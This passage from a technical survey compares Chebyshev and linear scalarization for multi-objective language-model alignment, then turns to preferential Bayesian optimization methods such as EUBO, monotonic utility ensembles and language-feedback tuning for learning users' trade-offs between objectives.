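Because only the worst shortfall counts, improvements on other objectives don't change the score. At equal weights, an answer scoring (0.4, 0.7) would tie with C, although it is briefer than C and no less thorough. Qiu and colleagues prove that, by varying the weights, Chebyshev scalarization can reach every Pareto-optimal policy, but also some policies that tie with one that is better on some objective and no worse on any. Using a smoothed version of the maximum makes it easier to separate these policies from the Pareto-optimal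 ones.

Even this rule selects C only if the system applies it to single answers, finding the largest weighted shortfall for each answer and then averaging. The coin flip between A and B then gets 0.50, and C wins with 0.30. If the system averages the shortfalls first, the coin flip gets 0.5 on each dimension, or 0.25 after weighting, and beats C. Qiu and colleagues apply the rule this second way, to expected scores, where its advantage is better control. A thoroughness weight of 0.7 then makes the policy produce A exactly 70% of the time.

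Training with a maximum is awkward because the dimension with the worst shortfall can change abruptly. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (2025) therefore uses a smoothed Chebyshev rule. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a failed attempt to use a smooth maximum inside PPO, a widely used training algorithm. PPO requires an estimate of how much better an action is than the policy's average, and applying the smooth maximum no longer yields one.

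### Tests on fronts with known dents

Jiang, Huang and Chen compared the two rules on two artificial fronts with known shapes. One was a quarter-circle whose axes were costs to minimize rather than scores to maximize, so it bulged away from the ideal point. With 16 evenly spaced weights, the linear rule found only the two endpoints of each front, while the Chebyshev rule found 16 different points.

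Learning a policy is harder than searching a known curve. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested 11 weight settings on a version of Deep Sea Treasure with a non-convex Pareto front. Linear weights again missed the trade-offs in the non-convex regions. Chebyshev weights found several of them but not the whole front.

In *GraphAllocBench*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built harder tests for conditioned policies, in which a simulated city planner divides resources among competing demands. They tried several rules for combining the objectives and found smoothed Chebyshev the most robust on highly non-convex fronts. On the simplest problem, which has a smooth convex front, their policy reached the full hypervolume in all five training runs. On two of the hardest non-convex problems, the best of four methods reached only 28% and 30% of the full hypervolume.

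Dents only partly explain those low figures. Both problems also have gaps in their fronts and sparse rewards, such as an objective that gives no reward until production passes a threshold. Results on the first problem also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points.

Jiang, Wang and colleagues also checked whether an objective's score rises with its weight, using a rank correlation rescaled so that 0.5 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. The policy that covered only 28% of the hypervolume scored 0.955 on this check. A system can therefore respond to a user's weights in the right direction and still be unable to offer most of the trade-offs.

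### Even weights, uneven trade-offs

A user may also miss trade-offs that are reachable. Developers often train or test a system at evenly spaced weights, but the outputs need not be evenly spaced. On the outward-bulging quarter-circle, moving the thoroughness weight from 0.5 to 0.6 shifts the best point by 11.3 degrees, while moving it from 0.9 to 1 shifts it by 6.3 degrees. A slider that set the weight would feel twice as sensitive in the middle as at the ends.

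SURF corrects the spacing. Write $s(w)$ for the distance travelled along the front as the weight rises from 0 to $w$. The fraction of the front covered is

$$\Phi(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(1)},$$

and the weights that divide the front into $N$ equal parts are $w_n = \Phi^{-1}(n/N)$. For four equal parts of the quarter-circle, they are 0, 0.293, 0.5, 0.707 and 1.

For a real model, nobody knows $\Phi$ in advance. SURF starts with evenly spaced weights, trains briefly at each one, and estimates $\Phi$ from the distances between neighbouring results. It then uses the estimate to choose new weights and repeats. Jiang, Huang and Chen prove that, for two objectives and under their convexity conditions, the error in this estimate shrinks to a floor proportional to $1/N^2$.

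On Deep Sea Treasure with a penalty, the largest gap between neighbouring points was 17 times the smallest with even weights and 1.45 times with SURF. In a second experiment, a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was trained to summarize Reddit posts, with rewards for summary quality and faithfulness. With six weight settings and the same training budget per setting, SURF reduced the ratio from 5.89 to 2.93, though the 2.93 is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5.35 across batches of 64 prompts. A steadier measure, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, fell from 0.65 to 0.30.

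Better spacing gives users a more useful set of options, but it doesn't change what their weights mean. If a user's choices imply a linear thoroughness weight of 0.293, the system should act on 0.293, even though the point it selects lies a quarter of the way along the front. Respacing is useful for a slider, or for deciding which models to train before any user arrives, but it can't make linear weights select C.

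### How dented are language-model fronts?

There seem to be no published measurements of how strongly language-model fronts curve. Plots of models trained on weighted sums can't establish this, because such training targets only supported points. A dent in the front would appear as a gap between two clusters, but uneven spacing can also produce a gap.

*ParetoHqD* (2025) found that several methods for aligning language models cover little of the front, and attributes this to linear weights. That explanation is uncertain, because SURF's results show that coverage can be patchy even where every point is supported.

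The closest measurements are of how much the rewards conflict. Lee and colleagues took responses from a model trained for neither objective and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair of responses the same way. Unrelated rewards would agree 50% of the time. Harmlessness and helpfulness agreed on 26% of pairs, humour and helpfulness on 36% to 38%, and summary quality and faithfulness on 44%. When the researchers replaced the summary-quality reward with another that also had little conflict with faithfulness, their model gave nearly identical responses at every weight. Even separate models for each weight spread out only slightly, which left a short front with little room for a harmful dent.

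*Harmony Harness* (2026) reports similarly narrow fronts in a search for better harnesses, the software around a language-model agent. On one coding benchmark, the front contained two harnesses in early rounds, but by the last round a single harness was best on both objectives. Outside language models, *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) compared two ways of reducing bias in a classifier, one using linear weights and one that doesn't assume convexity. They produced similar-looking fronts, though the second method covered much of the front with fewer weight settings.

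These results suggest that dents in average scores may often be small, but averaging over prompts can hide choices like the one between A, B and C. A more direct test would score a pool of answers to a single prompt, find the unsupported ones on the Pareto front, and ask people to compare them with the supported answers on either side. If people regularly preferred the answer in between to both neighbours, and the scores included everything they cared about, linear weights would be ruling out answers they like better.

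## Preferential Bayesian optimization, which learns a curved utility over the objectives

Modeling a user who prefers the balanced response C to both extremes requires a curved utility function. The Chebyshev rule gives one family of curves, but a real user's utility may have a threshold, a plateau or a peak. Preferential Bayesian optimization learns the shape from the user's choices. Bayesian optimization looks for good settings of something that is slow or expensive to test. It fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next test. The preferential version is for problems where nobody can write down a formula for "good", so a person has to judge the results.

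In *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes*, Lin, Astudillo and colleagues (2022) designed such a method for data scientists and engineers at Meta who tune the ranking rules of recommender systems. Each live test takes a long time and reports several metrics, and the person running it often can't say exactly how they would weigh one metric against another.

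### Utility as a Gaussian process

A linear model describes a user with one number per reward dimension, whereas a Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. It gives the user's utilities for any finite set of outputs a joint normal distribution, with a mean and a standard deviation for each output and a correlation for each pair. Outputs with similar scores have highly correlated utilities, so evidence about one also changes the estimate for the other.

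Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, worked out how to fit this model to comparisons, and most of the later methods build on theirs. A simple choice for the correlation between outputs with scores $y$ and $y'$ is

$$K(y,y') = \exp\!\Big(-\frac{\kappa}{2}\sum_i (y_i-y_i')^2\Big),$$

where a larger $\kappa$ lets utility change more abruptly from one output to the next. If $g$ is the utility function, the user picks $y$ over $y'$ with probability

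$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{g(y)-g(y')}{\sqrt{2}\,\lambda}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve and $\lambda$ plays the part of the temperature.

Suppose the chat assistant knows nothing about a user, so every output's utility has an expected value of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The user then picks P over Q. The table shows the new expected utilities when $\kappa$ is 4 and $\lambda$ is 0.1, including those of three outputs the user has never seen.

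| Output | Thoroughness, brevity | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| P | (0.8, 0.3) | 0.45 |
| Q | (0.4, 0.9) | −0.45 |
| Close to P | (0.7, 0.4) | 0.32 |
| Halfway between P and Q | (0.6, 0.6) | 0 |
| Better than P on both scores | (0.9, 0.4) | 0.41 |

The same model also fits the choices of the user who preferred C to A and C to B. After those two answers, C has an expected utility of 0.78 and A and B have −0.19 each, whereas the linear fit ranked C last.

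The exact posterior has no simple formula when there are many answers. Chu and Ghahramani use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on the most probable utilities. They choose $\kappa$ and $\lambda$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of distinct outputs, which hardly matters for a few dozen comparisons but would matter for a platform that pooled thousands.

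### Two models and a loop

Lin and colleagues use two Gaussian processes. The first, $f$, learns from experiments to predict the outcomes of a design, meaning the scores that result from the settings the experimenter controls. The second, $g$, learns from comparisons to predict the user's utility for a set of outcomes. The aim is to find the design $x$ with the highest $g(f(x))$.

Lin and colleagues did not try this, but in a merged language model the design could be the merging proportions. The first model would then learn how the proportions affect the scores, so the system wouldn't have to assume, as BPM does, that the best proportions equal the user's weights.

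The procedure starts with a batch of experiments on designs spread across the possible settings. Then it alternates between two stages. In the first, the user compares pairs of outcomes on a screen, and the system updates $g$ after every answer. In the second, the system selects a batch of new designs, runs the experiments and updates $f$. It selects the batch $x_1,\dots,x_q$ with the highest expected improvement,

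$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max\big\{0,\; \max_{i\le q} g(f(x_i)) - \max_{j\le n} g(f(x_j^{\text{old}}))\big\}\Big],$$

where the $n$ old designs are those already tested. The average runs over the uncertainty in both models, so a design can be worth testing because its outcomes are uncertain or because the user's opinion of them is. At the end, the user looks at the outcomes of all the tested designs and picks one.

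Keeping $g$ as a separate model saves the user's time because the system can ask about hypothetical outcomes straight away. Modeling preference directly as a function of the design would limit the user to comparing designs that have already been through an experiment.

### The expected utility of the better option

To select each question, Lin and colleagues use the expected utility of the best option, or EUBO:

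$$\text{EUBO}(y_1,y_2) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\{g(y_1),\,g(y_2)\}\big] = \mu_2 + \sigma\,\big[z\,\Phi(z) + \varphi(z)\big], \qquad z = \frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the mean utilities, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the utility difference, and $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. The system asks about the pair with the highest value.

Suppose the system can show one of two pairs, and $\sigma$ is 0.4 for both. The first pair has mean utilities of 0.5 and 0.5, so $z$ is 0 and EUBO is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.399, or about 0.66. The second pair has means of 0.6 and 0.2, so $z$ is 1 and EUBO is 0.2 + 0.4 × (0.841 + 0.242), or about 0.63. The system asks about the first pair, even though the second contains the outcome with the highest mean utility. Without a question, it would choose that outcome, for an expected utility of 0.60. If the user answers without error,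 asking about the first pair and choosing the outcome they prefer raises the expected utility to 0.66.

AMPLe's halving rule would rank a pair with means of 0.1 and 0.1 just as highly, because the answer is just as hard to predict. The EUBO of that pair is only 0.26, since learning which of two poor outcomes is less bad seldom changes the final choice. Selecting pairs by EUBO also avoids near-duplicates. For example, two similar outcomes with means of 0.6 and 0.5 might have a $\sigma$ of only 0.1, which gives an EUBO of 0.61.

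Lin and colleagues prove that for a user who makes no mistakes, the pair with the highest EUBO is the question that most improves the expected utility of the system's next choice. They adapt the earlier result that the best set of options to offer is also the best question to ask. For noisy users, they prove that the value of the chosen question is at most $0.43\lambda$ below that of the best noiseless question.

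The pairs must also be realistic. A rectangle that spans the lowest and highest value of every metric contains many combinations that no design can produce. Before each question, the system therefore draws one plausible version of the outcome function from $f$ and searches for the best pair among the outcomes possible under that version. As experiments accumulate, the versions differ less, and the questions concentrate on outcomes that designs can achieve.

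### Tests with simulated users

The test problems are simulators and standard benchmarks, each paired with two utility functions.

| Problem | Settings | Outcomes | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle safety | 5 | 3 | Piecewise linear; product of rising curves |
| DTLZ2 (synthetic) | 8 | 4 | Piecewise linear; closeness to a target |
| OSY (synthetic) | 6 | 8 | Piecewise linear; two goals under six constraints |
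| Car cab design | 7 | 9 | Piecewise linear; linear |

The piecewise linear utilities represent diminishing returns. In the vehicle problem, for example, utility rises by 8 per unit of the third outcome until that outcome reaches 0.8, and by 2 per unit after that.

Simulated users answered 75 comparisons in three rounds of 25 and picked the worse option 10% of the time. The system tested 16 or 32 designs at the start and 8 or 16 after each round. Choosing questions by EUBO led to higher utility than every other method except a search that knew the utility function from the start. Choosing questions for information gain did slightly worse. Drawing pairs from the whole rectangle also tended to do worse, because users were asked to compare outcomes that no design could achieve.

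Asking all 75 questions after the first batch of experiments worked about as well as spreading them over three rounds, with no statistically significant difference in the final utility. A system can therefore interrupt the user only once. However, the method that models preference directly from designs benefited considerably from several rounds.

EUBO tends to produce hard questions because it favours pairs of good outcomes. In a further test, errors were more likely when two utilities were close, and the researchers set the noise to give a 10% error rate among the top tenth of designs. With EUBO, the error rate ranged from 5% to 20% across problems and variants, but EUBO did at least as well as the other methods.

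The numbers of questions and mistakes come from five pilot studies with Meta staff, who took 7.8 to 12.7 seconds per comparison on average and made errors about 10% of the time. At that speed, 75 comparisons take roughly 15 minutes. However, the pilots used early versions of the method, and Lin and colleagues don't report testing whether real users ended up with better designs.

### Requiring utility to rise with each score

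In the first table, the model assigns a utility of 0.41 to the last output and 0.45 to P, although any sensible user would prefer the last output because it is both more thorough and briefer. A plain Gaussian process doesn't assume that higher scores are better, so it can give this output a lower utility simply because it differs from P.

Zintgraf and colleagues correct this by starting the model from a linear utility with equal weights instead of from zero, and by adding virtual comparisons in which every output beats the worst imaginable one and loses to the best imaginable one. Both additions helped in simulations with five objectives. But keeping the linear starting point throughout eventually gave worse results than not using it, because it pulled the estimates towards a shape that the user's utility didn't have. The best version dropped the linear starting point after five questions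 and kept the virtual comparisons.

A stricter approach is to build the model so that the utility can never fall when a score rises. *Bayesian Optimization with Preference Exploration using a Monotonic Neural Network Ensemble* (Wang, Branke and Poloczek, 2025) replaces the second Gaussian process with eight small neural networks. To guarantee this property, it passes each network's weights through an exponential function, which makes them positive. The networks start from different random values, and their disagreement measures the uncertainty.

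Across six test problems, this ensemble found better designs than the Gaussian process. Without the monotonic requirement, the ensemble did worse but still outperformed the Gaussian process, so part of the gain comes from using an ensemble of networks. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the Gaussian process because Wang and colleagues only let the system show outcomes from completed experiments, arguing that users may be disappointed to learn that an option they liked doesn't exist. Lifting this restriction helped the Gaussian process, but it still did worse than the ensemble.

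The requirement is right only if everyone wants more of every score. Lin and colleagues deliberately leave it out, citing a material that should be neither too stiff nor too flexible and a drug whose concentration should stay near a target. Length and emoji in chat answers are similar cases. In the Arena votes, almost half of users seemed to dislike emoji, and a model that forced utility to rise with the number of emoji could not represent those users' preferences. A developer could require utility to rise with accuracy and leave the style features unconstrained.

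### Rankings and requests for improvement

Users can give more information at a time than a single pairwise comparison. Zintgraf and colleagues let people insert each new option into a ranked list. They also tried clustering, where people pick a favourite and sort the rest into groups. In simulations, both methods led to better final choices than pairwise comparisons, especially for users whose answers were noisy.

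The advantage was smaller with people. An online study collected 50 responses from participants who chose between job offers that differed in salary, days at home and length of probation, using a written description of the preferences to follow. In one minute they answered about 15 pairwise questions but only 8 to 10 ranking or clustering ones, and all three types led to offers of similar value. Ranking was still the most popular choice for a decision tool, although participants rated it as slightly more effort.

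Two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam then used the system to choose signal settings for a busy area, with 11 objectives for delays and queues. Of 256 simulated settings, 75 were on the Pareto front. The experts stopped after 22 and 20 pairwise questions, and after 8 and 12 ranking questions. They reached the same setting with rankings but different ones with pairwise comparisons. Two people are too few to say much about accuracy, but the trial shows that users searching a fixed set of candidates can feel finished quite early, even with many objectives.

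*Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (Ozaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2023) also lets the user answer by looking at a single output and naming the score that most needs improvement. The system treats this improvement request as evidence that the utility function is steepest in the direction of that score.

Their main utility is a form of the Chebyshev rule,

$$U(y) = \min_i \frac{y_i}{w_i},$$

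with a Dirichlet prior on the weights. Suppose an output scores 0.6 for thoroughness and 0.3 for brevity, and the user asks for more brevity. Under this rule, only the score with the smallest ratio limits the utility, so $0.3/w_2$ must be below $0.6/w_1$, and the thoroughness weight must be below two thirds. If the user then sees an output scoring (0.3, 0.5) and asks for more thoroughness, the weight must also be above 0.375. With a linear utility, improvement requests would teach far less, because the user would name the dimension with the largest weight every time.

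A and B each have a score of zero, so the rule gives them zero utility under every positive weight vector, and C always wins. The model therefore fits the user who prefers C without learning anything about their weights, and it can't fit a user who prefers A. Ozaki and colleagues also describe a version with an adjustable reference point, which the system can estimate from comparisons.

They select questions by information gain. With ten objectives, the average distance between sampled and true weights fell to around 0.1 within a few tens of rounds, each with one comparison and one improvement request. For comparison, two weight vectors drawn at random from the test distribution lie a little under 0.3 apart, and equal weights lie about 0.2 from a typical user's weights. In most of the optimization tests, the system then did nearly as well as one that knew the user's weights. It fell behind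 when tuning an image classifier with ten objectives, one for each class, but still found good settings much faster than a search for the whole Pareto front.

Nearly all these simulated users followed the Chebyshev rule the system assumed. When the researchers gave users a more complicated utility, the Chebyshev model did no better than a Gaussian process constrained to be monotonic.

### Objectives that people can only compare

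All these methods apply when the objectives can be measured, but some can't be, such as the comfort of a walking aid. Astudillo, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Preferential Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, fit a separate Gaussian process to each objective, using comparisons on that objective alone. A person looks at two designs and says which is better on each objective, such as lane keeping and speed.

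The aim here is to map the Pareto front so that people can choose from it later. In each round, the system draws a random weight vector $\theta$ and two plausible versions of all the objectives from its posterior. For each version, it finds the design that maximizes

$$\min_j \theta_j y_j + \rho \sum_j \theta_j y_j,$$

where $\rho$ is a small constant that rules out designs that another one beats on some objective and matches on the rest. The person compares the two resulting designs. Changing the weights every round moves the search along the front.

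In one test, the method designs a policy for a simulated car that follows another car. The four objectives are lane keeping, speed, heading and collision avoidance. In a second test, it adjusts the gait of a simulated exoskeleton, a powered frame that helps a person walk. The method learns comfort from comparisons but measures energy use directly, since a sensor can record it. It covered the front better than its competitors in both tests, though two of them were close behind on the exoskeleton. Over all six test problems, it came second once and tied for first once.

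Asking for one overall verdict worked consistently worse than asking for separate ones. Astudillo and colleagues simulated a user and a technician who have to agree on a single answer each time, which makes the answers inconsistent. But separate verdicts take a lot of work. The car test required 440 judgements, four for each of 10 random and 100 selected questions. No people took part, and the simulated comfort score was a fixed combination of walking speed, pelvis acceleration and balance.

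Benavoli, Piga and Azzimonti (2021) learned hidden objectives from people's choices in *Choice functions based multi-objective Bayesian optimisation*, before Astudillo and colleagues introduced the framework they describe as the first of its kind. In the 2021 method, a person picks all the acceptable options from a set, such as three out of five. For each rejected option, some accepted option must be at least as good on every hidden objective and better on at least one. The person never names the objectives, and the system can estimate how many there are by adding one at a time and checking the predictions. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) puts this model of conflicting utilities and Chu and Ghahramani's single-utility model in one framework.

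### What a flexible curve costs

A linear model over ten scores has nine free weights, and each comparison narrows their range, which improves the utility estimate for every output. With a Gaussian process, a comparison mostly improves the estimates for outputs close to the two compared. If each score is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and $\kappa$ stays at 4, the utilities of two outputs a typical distance apart have a correlation of about 0.5 with two scores, 0.2 with five and 0.04 with ten. So with ten scores, comparing one pair barely changes the estimate for a typical other output.

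Several things reduce this problem. The outputs on a Pareto front fill only a small part of the space, and EUBO limits its questions to the promising outputs among them. Chu and Ghahramani also describe a version with a separate $\kappa$ for each score, which can learn to ignore scores that don't affect the user's choices. Even so, Ozaki and colleagues expect a Gaussian process to need more answers than their simpler model. Wang and colleagues found that a linear model did slightly better than their networks when the true utility was linear, but worse on every other problem.

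A system could start with linear weights and switch to a curve only when the user's choices contradict them, as choosing C over both A and B does. Zintgraf and colleagues use a simple version of this, with a linear starting point that they drop after a fixed number of questions. They note that a more principled rule would be better.

### Feedback in words

Feedback in natural language could reduce the number of questions. In *LILO* (from Meta and Cambridge), the user answers open questions in each round, such as which results they like and what should change. A language model reads all the feedback so far and uses it to label up to 64 pairs of past outcomes. A Gaussian process learns from these labels, and expected improvement selects the next experiments. Labelling pairs worked better than asking the language model for a numerical score for each outcome.

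In tests on ten combinations of problem and utility, one message per round could do as well as 8 to 16 comparisons. A message can describe the whole curve, for instance that a metric stops mattering past a threshold, while a comparison covers only two outcomes. The advantage of messages was largest in the first rounds and faded as comparisons accumulated. Language models that chose the experiments themselves sometimes started well but hardly improved afterwards, which supports letting the statistical model choose them.

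The exchange rate of 8 to 16 is probably too generous for real people. A language model played the user, and its instructions described its exact utility function, including thresholds and priorities that people state much less reliably. The same model, Llama 3.3 70B, also interpreted the feedback in the main tests, which may have made misunderstandings rarer.

One experiment tunes four decoding parameters, including sampling temperature and maximum length, for a language model that summarizes news articles. The simulated user cares about readability and overlap with a reference summary. *LILO* matched the best competing methods when they received the maximum feedback, either six error-free comparisons or four exact utility values per round. When they received less feedback, *LILO* improved faster than they did.

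This version learns utility as a function of the settings, so what it learns about a reader applies only to that summarizer. Lin and colleagues learn a separate utility over the scores, which would be easier to reuse because the same curve could rank candidate answers to a new request or guide a different model that is scored on the same objectives.
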